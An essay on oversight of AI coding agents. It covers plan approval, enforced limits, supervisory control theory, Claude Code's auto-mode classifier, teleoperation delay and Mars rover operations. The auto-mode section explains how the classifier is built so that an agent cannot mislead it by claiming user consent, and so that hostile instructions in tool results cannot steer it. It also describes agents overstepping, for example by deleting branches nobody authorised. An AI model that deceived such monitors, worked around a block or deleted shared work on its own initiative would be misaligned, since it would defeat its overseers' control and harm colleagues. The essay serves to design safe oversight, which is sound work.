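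Some errors also arise only after approval. In He and colleagues' trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It succeeded in at most 6% of cases when it ran automatically and in 22–23% when participants checked each step. Approving a plan gives little control if the agent departs from it, and *From Plan to Action* (2026) notes that earlier researchers mostly assumed that agents follow their plans.

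One remedy is for the user to approve the plan and have the agent stop for confirmation at a chosen point within it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested confirmation at intermediate steps with 48 participants, after an earlier study had found people dissatisfied with confirming only at the end. Intermediate confirmation cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. In the branch example, the best place to stop is after the agent has listed the branches and before it deletes any, because it can then tell the user exactly which 14 it plans to delete and where they are.

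## The case for setting limits and letting the agent act

Having an agent stop after it lists the branches works well if somebody is there to answer. If nobody is, as at three in the morning, the agent either waits until somebody returns or carries on unsupervised. Limits avoid this problem because people decide before the run starts. A team can spend an hour discussing whether agents should ever delete branches from the shared server, and can ask the colleagues who use those branches. The harness then applies the answer almost instantly to every command, and equally strictly however long the run.

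Setting limits also gives people more time to review results, since someone who no longer has to answer 40 prompts can read what the agent produced. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for merging into a project). This figure is consistent with the argument that constant prompts slow work down, but people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

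Many users already set limits, often careless ones. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered Python or similar programs, which can do almost anything to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A well-designed limit would replace very little checking by these users.

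### What a limit can restrict

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls the full set of permitted behaviour a "behavioral envelope". A team writes the envelope down before the agents start, and software outside the agents enforces it. The table shows four things an envelope can restrict, with invented limits for the branch request.

| What the limit restricts | Example | What could still go wrong |
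|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agent has no access to the shared server | It deletes local branches that hold the only copy of someone's work |
| Kinds of action | The agent may list and create branches but not delete them | It overwrites a branch with an older version |
| Time or money | The agent may take 25 actions and spend $1 | It deletes all 14 branches in one action |
| Conditions for stopping | The agent must ask before deleting more than five branches | It deletes five that somebody needs |

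The limits work better together. An agent that can reach the server but cannot delete anything there is much safer than one with only a spending cap. A sample specification from Luo and Leon-Garcia lets a coordinating agent start at most three helpers and make at most 25 tool calls. It also limits the whole application to $1 and three minutes, and requires a person to approve any note before an agent writes it.

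The software can allow an action, block it, pass it to a person, or change it, for example by removing confidential text. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three such specifications 50 times each, with a script approving every request meant for a person. The runs therefore show that the software can stop at a checkpoint, but they don't measure how well a person would decide there.

Approvals can also work like a budget. If software records an approval as a simple "yes", an agent may be able to use it repeatedly. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) treat each approval as a token that one action uses up. If there are no tokens at the start, the agent can never execute more actions than were approved, however persuasively it words its request. The token can also carry a digital fingerprint of the file the person approved, so the agent cannot substitute another.

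Some limits are easier to enforce exactly than others. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Software can add up the day's payments to each recipient and refuse any that would exceed a cap. It can also refuse every message after the user withdraws access. But enforcing a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires judging what counts as personal information, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

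Ray also proves that a check before each action cannot enforce a promise about the future. Suppose every payment must eventually be confirmed. Refusing all payments would block good ones, but if the software allows a payment and the confirmation never comes, it cannot take the money back.

### What a supervisor can enforce by refusing

Supervisory control theory provides a general test of whether a limit can hold. It is separate from Sheridan's work on human operators, despite the similar name. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce, such as a factory machine starting a job, breaking down and returning to service. A supervisor watches these events and decides which ones to prevent next. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that it is called a "supervisor"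 to distinguish it from a conventional controller, which makes things happen.

An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it. Starting a machine is controllable, while a breakdown is not. Gu and Zhu count an AI agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, because the harness can block them. Tool results, incidents and human decisions are uncontrollable. An agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls, which is why *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also places its checks there.

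Let L be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, and K the set that the team accepts. K̄ contains every sequence in K along with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

If an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable history, the longer history must also be acceptable. Otherwise the system can reach a point where nothing has gone wrong yet but the supervisor can no longer prevent a violation. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour in K, the set of acceptable histories, only if K meets this condition. If K doesn't meet it, K still has a single largest part that does, although that part may be empty. This part gives the least restrictive safe limits.

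For example, suppose a hosting service deletes marked branches overnight. The agent marks a branch (m), a colleague uploads new work to it (w), and the service deletes it (d). The team forbids deleting a branch after new work has arrived. The sequence mw doesn't break this rule, but it can be followed by d, which does, because the harness does not run the nightly job and cannot stop it.

The harness therefore has to block m, even though marking a branch does no harm in itself. This is safe, but the agent can never clean up anything. If the team changed the service so that each deletion needed a final confirmation, the harness could let the agent mark branches and then withhold confirmation if new work appeared.

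Gu and Zhu found the same problem in a model of an agent that releases software. Once a release had started, it went live without any further step that the harness could block. An incident could freeze all releases in the meantime, so no safe supervisor could let the agent start one. The supervised system could visit 20 of the model's 30 reachable states, and no release was under way in any of those 20. Splitting the release into a preparation step and a publishing step solved the problem, because the harness could block publishing during a freeze.

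### When the warning arrives late

In these examples the supervisor sees every event as soon as it happens. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Feng Lin and Wonham, 1988) deals with supervisors that see less. Let P(s) be what the supervisor sees of a history s. If P(s) = P(s′), the supervisor has the same information after s and s′, so it must make the same decision after both, even if it would have chosen differently with full knowledge.

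K is observable if no action is acceptable after one history and unacceptable after another that looks the same to the supervisor, so that partial information never forces a mistake. Ramadge and Wonham report a theorem for any K that contains all the beginnings of its own sequences: a supervisor with partial information can produce exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

Keeping a system safe with partial information often requires extra caution. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, two vehicles use a one-way track with four sections, and the supervisor cannot detect one of the crossings between sections. It therefore holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, even when the first two sections are empty. According to Wonham and colleagues, a supervisor that cannot see everything may also have no single least restrictive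 solution.

A delay has a similar effect, because an event that the supervisor has not yet heard about looks the same as one that never happened. Suppose the agent now deletes branches directly, and a remote supervisor can refuse each deletion. Notices of a colleague's new work take up to ten minutes to reach the supervisor.

| What has happened | What the supervisor has seen | Is deletion acceptable? |
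|---|---|---|
| No new work | Nothing | Yes |
| New work, notice still on its way | Nothing | No |
| New work, notice received | New work | No |

The supervisor cannot tell the top two rows apart. If it allows deletion whenever it has seen no notice, the agent can delete the colleague's work before the notice arrives. If it refuses in those cases, the agent can never delete an old branch. Thinking harder or responding faster would not help, because the supervisor does not yet have the fact it needs.

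One solution is to block new uploads before the deletion. The server locks the branch at 2:00, and any notice of work uploaded before that will arrive by 2:10. If none has arrived by then, the supervisor can safely allow the deletion, though colleagues can't add to the branch for those ten minutes.

The other solution, which doesn't depend on the notice, is for the server to delete the branch only if it still matches the version the agent listed. The server has to compare and delete in a single operation, or new work could arrive between the two.

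The lock works only because the delay has a known maximum. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels*, note that researchers commonly assume such a maximum and treat any later message as lost. If the notice of new work can be lost, silence at 2:10 doesn't prove that there is no new work. A person who will read a report "when they get a chance" also sets no maximum delay.

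*Control of Networked Discrete Event Systems* (Lin, 2014) extends the theory to cases where observations sent to the supervisor, or commands it sends back, arrive late or not at all. A suitable supervisor exists if and only if the limit satisfies two stricter conditions, network controllability and network observability. Zhu and colleagues describe one model in which several uncontrollable events can occur before the next command arrives. The supervisor then has to consider whether an action would be acceptable both in the last known state and after each possible run of those events.

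Later work also helps supervisors deal better with this uncertainty. *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating a system's state when both observations and commands can be late or lost, taking into account the commands already issued. But even with a good estimate, a supervisor knows only which branches might contain new work.

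A person who learns of the agent's actions only from a final report learns of them too late to block them. Each proposed action passes through the harness before it runs, so the harness can block it. This is the formal argument for enforcing limits in the harness.

Reports of events elsewhere, such as a colleague's new work or a freeze on releases, can still reach the harness late. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source before allowing an action that depends on such an event. Their safety proof requires that every relevant event reach the harness before it allows the next action, and that nothing else happen between the decision and its effect.

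### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is a widely used example of this approach. It combines fixed rules with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action before it runs. As Anthropic describes it, a proposed action takes one of three routes:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter.
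- The agent can freely edit files inside the project, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can review the changes.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the starting of other agents.

Auto mode does not apply user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, a user who had once allowed all Python commands would have exempted some of the most dangerous actions from the check.

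The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass, and the harness runs them. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reviews the same information and reasons through it before deciding. This keeps the check fast for ordinary commands and means the classifier blocks fewer harmless ones.

In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not cause a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. It removed the tool results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. In tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. When the classifier received only the agent's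 actions, it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This design can block legitimate actions because the classifier has limited information. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier gets the same input whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it, so it must make the same decision in both cases. Anthropic has it block the action because the job could belong to someone else.

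Anthropic has since given the classifier information that distinguishes such cases. Anthropic now gives the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. It also checks whether a destination for code is public or private, because uploading a file that is routine to store privately can leak it if the destination is public.

The classifier applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared resources. By default, it treats only the project the agent is working in as trusted, but users can add their own servers and services. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

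In the branch deletion case, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", but the agent chose which branches to delete. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should block the deletion.

After a refusal, the agent keeps running. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, not to work around the block. For example, it might delete only local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it has no way to ask, it stops.

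Each new attempt after a refusal requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that a supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each step can cause far more refusals overall than a stricter one. In their example, a release agent tends to request deployment too early, but only after the tests have passed and before the security scan. The harness can avoid many refusals by making the agent run the scan first, which is worthwhile when the chance of an early request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%.

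The same checks apply when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives its task as a user message, so the task would look authorised even if the user had never asked for it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover. The classifier also checks the second agent's actions at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

### What reviewing finished work adds

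Limits restrict what an agent may do, but Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that an application can stay within them and still produce inaccurate or incomplete work. Somebody therefore has to judge the result, which in software usually happens in a pull request.

Auto mode suits this arrangement because its default rules let an agent upload changes to its own working branch but not directly to the main one. The agent can work for hours without altering the version everyone else uses. A person then reads the changes and decides whether to merge them. Like the publishing step in Gu and Zhu's release model, the merge is a final action that someone can refuse after the work is done.

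Several companies use auto mode in this way. Anthropic reports that an Adobe team has agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and that engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and have pull requests ready by morning. The teams don't have to watch the agents work, but they still need time to review the output.

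A pull request shows an agent's changes to files, but not a branch it deleted from the server, an email it sent to a customer or money it spent on computing. The limits therefore need to be strictest for actions that don't appear in the pull request or that nobody can reverse. They can be looser for changes that a reviewer can see and reject.

### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to limits is that whoever sets them has to imagine what might go wrong. A person who sees each action can notice something no rule covers, such as a discount of 90% where 9% would make sense. The harness will not stop the agent from typing that number into a file it may edit. If the reviewer misses it too, restoring the file later will not cancel the orders customers have already placed.

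One reply is that limits needn't list every harm if they block everything that nobody has permitted. An agent with access to a single folder cannot delete a company's backups, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Auto mode similarly treats only the current project as trusted at first. This works against unfamiliar actions and destinations, but it would not catch the mistaken discount, which is a familiar action in a permitted place.

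A classifier can judge an action's meaning as well as its type, so it might catch some of these cases. But in Anthropic's first test on real cases, a classifier missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. Ray shows that once a check makes the best possible use of its information, it can miss fewer harmful actions only by blocking more harmless ones. Better information can improve this trade-off. Without it, a team that insists on a very low miss rate may end up with a check that blocks everything.

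Formal proofs do not remove this problem. The guarantee from Gu and Zhu covers which actions happen, in what order and how often, but it does not stop a permitted action from having harmful contents or a person from approving a malicious file. It also depends on an accurate description of the real system. If the harness misclassifies a command to delete the live database as one to delete a test copy, it can follow every rule and still allow the deletion.

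## Is checking every step practical when feedback is slow?

A person who checks every step can catch errors that no limit covers, such as the 90% discount. But each check takes time, and it takes longer when the person has to wait to see what the last step did. In the 1960s, engineers preparing for work on the Moon measured this time using teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. An operator on Earth would see a robot arm move five to six seconds after commanding it, because the signals would have to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite. Some people had assumed that such a delay would make remote handling impossible.

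### Moving, then waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a simple remote hand that could move in two directions and close its two fingers. The operators had a clear view of the hand but not of the controls. The experimenters delayed the hand's response by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

A person reaching for a block watches their hand and corrects it continuously, but this doesn't work when the view is delayed. Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991), in *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay*, give the example of an operator who stops pouring a liquid when the right amount appears to have left the container, while the remote arm keeps pouring for the length of the delay.

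Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested simple and complex tasks and found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made one movement, stopped, and waited to see where the remote hand had ended up before making the next. Engineers call this "move and wait". Each movement is "open loop", meaning that the operator completes it without feedback. With this strategy, operators could work accurately despite the delay.

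People also move and wait at much shorter delays. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, a study of robotic surgery, many participants did so at delays of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. But waiting protects accuracy only if the person is free to wait. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports that people tracing a path preserved their accuracy at delays above 1.5 seconds by pausing. When the experimenters set the pace so that participants couldn't pause, accuracy fell substantially, and some people failed to finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

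### How much time the waits add

Because operators moved and waited so consistently, Sheridan and Ferrell could predict how long a delayed task would take. Let T₀ be the time the task takes without a delay, D the delay, and R the person's reaction time. After each movement, the operator waits D to see the result and then needs R to start the next movement. If there are N such movements, the waits add N(R + D). The operator also needs one more D at the end to see that the hand has grasped the block. The total time is therefore

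T = T₀ + N(R + D) + D

Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the same relation with T₀ written out:

T = R + Σ(mᵢ + wᵢ) + N(R + D) + G + D

Here mᵢ is the duration of movement i, wᵢ is the wait after it, and G is the time to grasp the block. The delay has its own terms, so wᵢ must mean only the short pause the operator would make anyway. Otherwise the sum would count the delay twice.

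For example, suppose an operator must wait for feedback eight times during a task that would take half a minute without delay. Ignoring reaction time, a 3-second delay adds 8 × 3 = 24 seconds, so the task takes under a minute. A 20-minute delay, which is possible for a signal to Mars and back, adds 8 × 20 = 160 minutes, so the task takes more than two and a half hours, even though the operator does the same work.

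Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the difficulty of the movement, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be covered to the error allowed at the end. Halving the allowed error therefore adds as many waits as doubling the distance.

McCandlish's computer simulation tested the relation over longer delays. Three operators, one of them McCandlish, used a pair of on-screen fingers to pick up a block and lower it into a hole. Each completed ten runs at each delay. The table shows averages across the three.

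| Delay | Completion time | Commands used | Extra time ÷ delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 s | 21 | – |
| 3.2 s | 122 s | 26 | 12 |
| 8.0 s | 180 s | 28 | 12 |
| 12.8 s | 259 s | 30 | 14 |

Dividing the extra time by the delay gives a rough estimate of the number of waits. This estimate stays close to 12 until the longest delay, where it rises, which suggests that long waits may also make people work less well. Two of the three operators used over 60% more commands at 12.8 seconds than with no delay, and McCandlish suspected that irritation was partly to blame.

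*Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) discusses a 2018 experiment in which the time needed to steer a simple robot also rose linearly with the delay.

### Delay hurts precise work most

Sheridan and Ferrell's remote hand was very simple. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that copied the operator's arm and hand. It could move in three directions and turn about three axes. The operator watched it on a television screen. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape from one recorder, which recorded the picture, to a second, which played it back.

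Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. There were 360 trials, half with the delay. With the delay, all three students alternated between moving and waiting, although nobody had suggested it, and the tasks took about ten times as long. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, as the relation predicts once it includes reaction time.

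Black also timed three parts of each task: getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. The delay increased the share of time spent positioning. In the plate task, a tighter hole made no clear difference when the students could see what they were doing without delay, but it significantly slowed positioning when their view was delayed.

This is partly because a delay rules out quick trial and error. The flat television picture made depth hard to judge, so when there was no delay, the students moved an object rapidly back and forth until it looked right. With a delay, they would have had to wait after each small movement.

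Waiting also caused new mistakes. The students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil a careful alignment. They could not feel what the remote arm was touching, and sometimes pressed its jaws so hard against the table that it could no longer move sideways. A student might not correct this for several rounds of moving and waiting, particularly if they were afraid of losing an otherwise good position.

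### Working from glimpses

McCandlish also tested what happens when the operator sees the work only in brief glimpses, as might be necessary if the connection can carry only a few pictures. The operators either had a continuous view or saw the screen for 0.6 seconds every 4.3 seconds, about a seventh of the time. McCandlish combined each view with three delays of up to 3.2 seconds and three settings for how sluggishly the fingers responded while holding the block.

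With intermittent vision, the number of commands rose by between 3% and 24% in the nine combinations, and average completion times rose by between 18% and 44%. The abstract's statement that intermittent vision did not seem to impair performance is roughly true of the commands, but not of the times. McCandlish had told the operators to use few commands and not to hurry, so the command count was the main measure, but the extra time would matter to anyone paying for the operators' work.

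A further test replaced the glimpses of a moving picture with still snapshots. One newcomer took 176 seconds with snapshots and 140 with moving glimpses, but he did all the snapshot runs first, when he had less practice. Two other people's average times did not differ significantly, and the more experienced of them preferred the snapshots because he found them less confusing. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity channel might be enough for remote handling, or that several operators could share one channel.

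The operators managed with so little information because, when the screen went dark, they could work out where the fingers would be when it lit up again. They knew what they had last commanded, and the block moved only when they moved it or dropped it.

### Leaving part of the job to the machine

When feedback is slow, an operator can save time by waiting for it less often. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed supervisory control for this purpose in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*. The operator gives a command such as "pick up the block" and waits once, while the machine makes the small corrections itself, without the feedback delay.

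McCandlish had tested a basic version with two operators. The operator could start one automatic routine to grasp and lift the block, another to search for the hole, and a third to lower the block and let go. The operator still had to bring the fingers near the right place and could switch off a routine at any time.

| Delay | Method | Time, operator A | Time, operator B | Commands, A | Commands, B |
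|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | By hand | 90 s | 91 s | 20 | 22 |
| None | All three routines | 140 s | 129 s | 19 | 17 |
| 12.8 s | By hand | 260 s, later 210 s | 230 s | 32, later 30 | 24 |
| 12.8 s | All three routines | 207 s | 286 s | 21 | 16 |

With no delay, the routines made the task take about 50% longer, which irritated both operators. With a 12.8-second delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third, and both operators found the work much easier. But the routines did not clearly save time. Operator A's time fell from 260 seconds to 207 with the routines, but he then took only 210 when he repeated the task by hand, so most of the improvement may have come from practice. Operator B was slower with the routines.

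McCandlish had expected the routines to save time by removing many of the waits. But the operators still waited to make sure one part had worked before starting the next. They also wanted occasional snapshots while a routine was running, to check that it was doing what they intended and not wasting time.

The routines did not clearly reduce errors either. At first, the operators thought they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and timing. McCandlish saw some signs that the routines made people more careless, but the number of failed runs did not differ significantly.

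Longer delays strengthen the case for routines. Suppose a routine replaces five waits for feedback with one but takes 45 seconds longer to do the work. With a 3-second delay, it saves only 12 seconds of waiting, so the job takes longer overall. With a 20-minute delay, it saves 80 minutes. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, report that supervisory control is the most widely accepted method for delays of several minutes. These savings depend on the routine working correctly, since an operator who discovers a failure 20 minutes later has lost far more than 45 seconds.

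### Acting on a prediction

Another remedy is a predictive display, a simulation of the remote arm and its surroundings that the operator watches instead of the delayed video. The operator moves the simulated arm, which responds at once, and the real arm follows the same commands later. Some displays draw the prediction over the delayed video so that the operator can see where the two differ.

If the model is wrong, the real arm may miss an object that the simulated arm touched, or press too hard against one that is closer than the model shows. Penin and Matsumoto describe a paradox known as the Roseborough Dilemma. A poor model makes the display unreliable, but if the model is nearly perfect, engineers could program the whole task and do without the operator. They answer that perfect models don't exist in practice. They treat the display as a source of approximate cues until the real information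 arrives, and rely on the remote arm to handle small differences, for example by giving way slightly when it touches something.

*Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports a recent experiment in which a predictive model modestly helped people use a surgical robot to move small pegs. The model cut completion time by 4.0% at a delay of 0.3 seconds and by 13.6% at 0.9 seconds. But people who had the model at 0.9 seconds still took about 20% longer than people without it at 0.6 seconds.

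Paul and colleagues took the idea further with "teleprogramming". Their operator also works in a simulation, using a control arm that pushes back when the simulated arm touches an object. But the software does not send the real arm a copy of each movement. It works out what the operator is doing and turns this into short written commands. If the operator slides the simulated arm along a surface into the corner of a box, the commands might be:

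- Move to this point and watch for contact with the surface.
- On contact, keep pressing with this much force.
- Slide along the surface to the corner and watch for contact there.

The remote robot carries out the commands in order, like a program run line by line as it is typed. The operator can work ahead without waiting, so the length of the delay matters much less. The commands contain no instructions for handling errors. Paul and colleagues considered it impossible to anticipate every error, especially as each correction can fail too.

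The robot stops when a command doesn't work as expected and sends back what it has sensed. The operator's display flashes and returns to the point where the robot got stuck, and the operator tries something else from there. Anything the operator did in the simulation after that point no longer counts. In 1991 the team had built the simulation and the control arm but had not started on this recovery process, so their report doesn't show how well operators recover.

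The method handles errors that the robot can sense. If the model puts a wall 2 centimetres too far away, the robot touches the wall early and stops. But if two identical boxes have swapped places, the robot meets a surface where it expected one, finishes every command and works on the wrong box. This would be a silent error, much like the branch deletion.

### What carries over to AI agents

For an agent, the delay comes mostly from the person. The software can show an approval prompt almost immediately, but the user may be in a meeting. The relation still applies if D is the time until the user looks at the prompt and R is the time they need to read it and decide:

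extra time = number of checks × (time until the person looks + time to decide)

Suppose a run produces 40 approval prompts. If the user is at their desk and answers each in 15 seconds, the checks add 10 minutes. If the user takes 20 minutes on average to get to each prompt, the checks add more than 13 hours. With the same 20-minute delay, stopping only twice, once for a plan and once before an irreversible action, adds 40 minutes.

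The wait for a person can be shortened, unlike the travel time of a radio signal. A user can agree to be available for the ten minutes when the agent will need them, or a colleague can answer instead. The user can also do other work while the agent runs, whereas Black's students had to stay at the controls and hold an arm still. However, deciding whether a colleague still needs a branch takes longer than the 0.2 seconds that Sheridan and Ferrell could set as reaction time.

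An approval prompt shows the user a description of the agent's next action, whereas a teleoperator using move and wait sees the result of the last movement. Like a predictive display, this description may be wrong because it depends on a model of what the action will do. But the user can stop a harmful action before it happens, while a teleoperator who sees that the last movement caused damage can only prevent more.

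The results on intermittent vision apply least well to AI agents. McCandlish's operators could manage with glimpses because they had commanded every movement and knew roughly what to expect next. An agent chooses its own actions and keeps working while the user is away. If it takes three actions a minute and the user looks every 20 minutes, it takes 60 actions between looks. The user can see the current state of the files but can't fill in from memory what happened since the last look. For glimpses to work as well as they did for McCandlish's operators, the user would need either an agent that does little between looks or an accurate report of what it did.

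The automatic routines are more like an agent than the remote hand is, but an agent is much less predictable. Each routine did one short job in a fixed way, and the operators knew what the job was. If they still wanted to check on a routine that lowered a block, a user has more reason to check on an agent that decides for itself how to clean up a server.

Black's results suggest where to use a limited number of checks. Moving the arm across the table needed little care until the last few centimetres, which needed a great deal. An agent's work is often uneven in the same way, although the care a step needs usually depends more on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone can undo it than on physical precision. In the branch example, the deletion is worth even a 20-minute wait, because a mistake there could waste much more time than that.

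Even a few checks become impractical if the wait for each is long enough. If a reviewer looks at the work once a day, a task that has to stop for review eight times takes more than a week.

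## Is one report a day enough? Evidence from Mars rovers

The teams that operate NASA's Mars rovers review the work about once a day, and the rovers still travel long distances. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the Perseverance rover, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) that the rover drove 45.22 kilometres between its landing in February 2021 and 11 October 2026, farther than any other vehicle on another world. The rover's own navigation software evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of that distance.

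Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022) explain in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* that the team can typically send the rover commands at most once per sol, a Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The rover carries out those commands alone, and the team learns the results afterwards. Signal delay alone would allow far more frequent intervention. A radio signal takes about 12 minutes to cross the average distance between Earth and Mars, so an operator who sent a command and waited would see the result about 25 minutes later.

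### One planning cycle

The cycle begins when data from the latest sol arrive. Three teams work on every planning day. The downlink team assesses what the rover has just done, the tactical uplink team writes, checks and sends the next commands, and the campaign team prepares plans for the few sols after that.

A downlink analyst reviews the driving data and gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for more driving. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, list the questions that usually settle the matter:

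- Did a fault stop the drive early, or were there any warnings?
- Is the rover stable, with all its wheels on the ground?
- Do the latest images show a hazard near or under it?
- After an autonomous drive, does the rover's map of the terrain show anything unusual nearby?

The analyst waits until then to look at how well the drive went, including wheel slip, odd path choices and unusual motor readings. Trouble in the middle of a long drive rarely matters for the next one if the rover finished in good condition.

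The connection can't always carry all the data before the next planning shift, so the team gives each kind a priority. The order largely follows the analyst's questions.

| Priority | Data | What it helps the analyst judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Event messages, basic measurements, images taken after the drive, records of any anomaly | Whether the rover is safe and why it stopped |
| High | Detailed record of the motion, final terrain map | How the drive went and what lies under the rover |
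| Medium | Details of the paths the software considered | Why it chose its route |
| Lowest | Most of the navigation images taken during the drive | What the rover drove over |

A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of navigation images. The team normally retrieves about one image pair in five, plus the last five pairs. If a fault ends the drive, the rover may automatically send the last few pairs at high priority. An analyst who notices something odd can request others, but only until new images overwrite them on the rover. This resembles an agent sending a short report and keeping a longer log, except that people decided before the drive what the short version must contain.

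Planning the next sol involves scientists and engineers with different priorities. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists choose observations while engineers run simulations to check which ones are feasible and how many will fit. They must agree on a plan before the deadline for sending commands.

Specialists called rover planners sketch the route for a drive on a 3D model of the terrain, which they build from rover and orbital images. Software turns the sketch into commands, which can run to hundreds or thousands of lines for complex activities. The planners simulate the drive and check the commands against the mission's flight rules, which are restrictions meant to prevent faults and unsafe behaviour. Once the commands have gone to Mars, the team waits for the next batch of data.

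An operator who collects rock samples typically helps plan an activity on the first day, commands it on the second and assesses the result on the third. If the activity fails, the same operator joins the shift that has to fix it. The operator therefore assesses the result knowing what the plan was supposed to achieve, which a colleague who reviews an agent's work often does not know.

### What the rover may do on its own

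When the planners have recent images, they usually choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres. After that they switch on AutoNav, the rover's navigation software, and give it waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart. AutoNav photographs the ground ahead, maps its shape and chooses a path around obstacles. It recognises only shapes, so it could treat a flat sand trap as good ground. The planners therefore draw "keep-out zones" around sand traps and anything else the rover should avoid.

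Other software checks whether the rover should stop. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that the software tests for dozens of possible faults eight times a second while the rover is moving, and for several more about once a metre. A drive ends if AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover tilts too far, its wheels slip too much or it runs out of time. Any fault blocks all further driving until a command clears it. Commands in the plan can clear some expected faults, such as reaching the time limit, but people generally have to clear unexpected ones.

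During that first year and a half, 148 of 169 drives succeeded, 15 ended with an unexpected fault, and problems unrelated to driving prevented the other six. In some of the 15, the rover stopped as intended because it had exceeded a limit set by the planners. On sol 548, it covered only 20 metres of a planned 200 because its wheels slipped by 65.5% on a sand ripple, above the limit of 60%. The planners had not expected trouble, since the rover had crossed the same ripple easily four months earlier.

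Three sols later they tried again with a limit of 90% on any single measurement. This time a second limit, on average slip, stopped the rover. After studying the data from both attempts, they changed all the slip limits, and on sol 555 the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres. Crossing the ripple took a week, but at each stop people could look at new evidence before allowing more risk.

Strict limits can also stop a rover that is in no danger. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) describes rocky ground in 2024 where AutoNav repeatedly found no path that its settings allowed. For about two months, people planned the drives instead, and the rover went only as far as they could see well enough to plan safely. It averaged 43 metres per drive, compared with 130 for AutoNav drives over the mission, although the harder ground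 probably accounts for part of the difference.

The team responded by loosening some settings. Over several months it raised the steepest tilt that AutoNav could plan for from 16 degrees to 20 and then to 24, making the last increase only after thousands of simulated drives. It did not change a separate limit that stops the rover if its measured tilt exceeds 25 degrees, so the rover would still stop if a mistake in AutoNav's planning tilted it too far.

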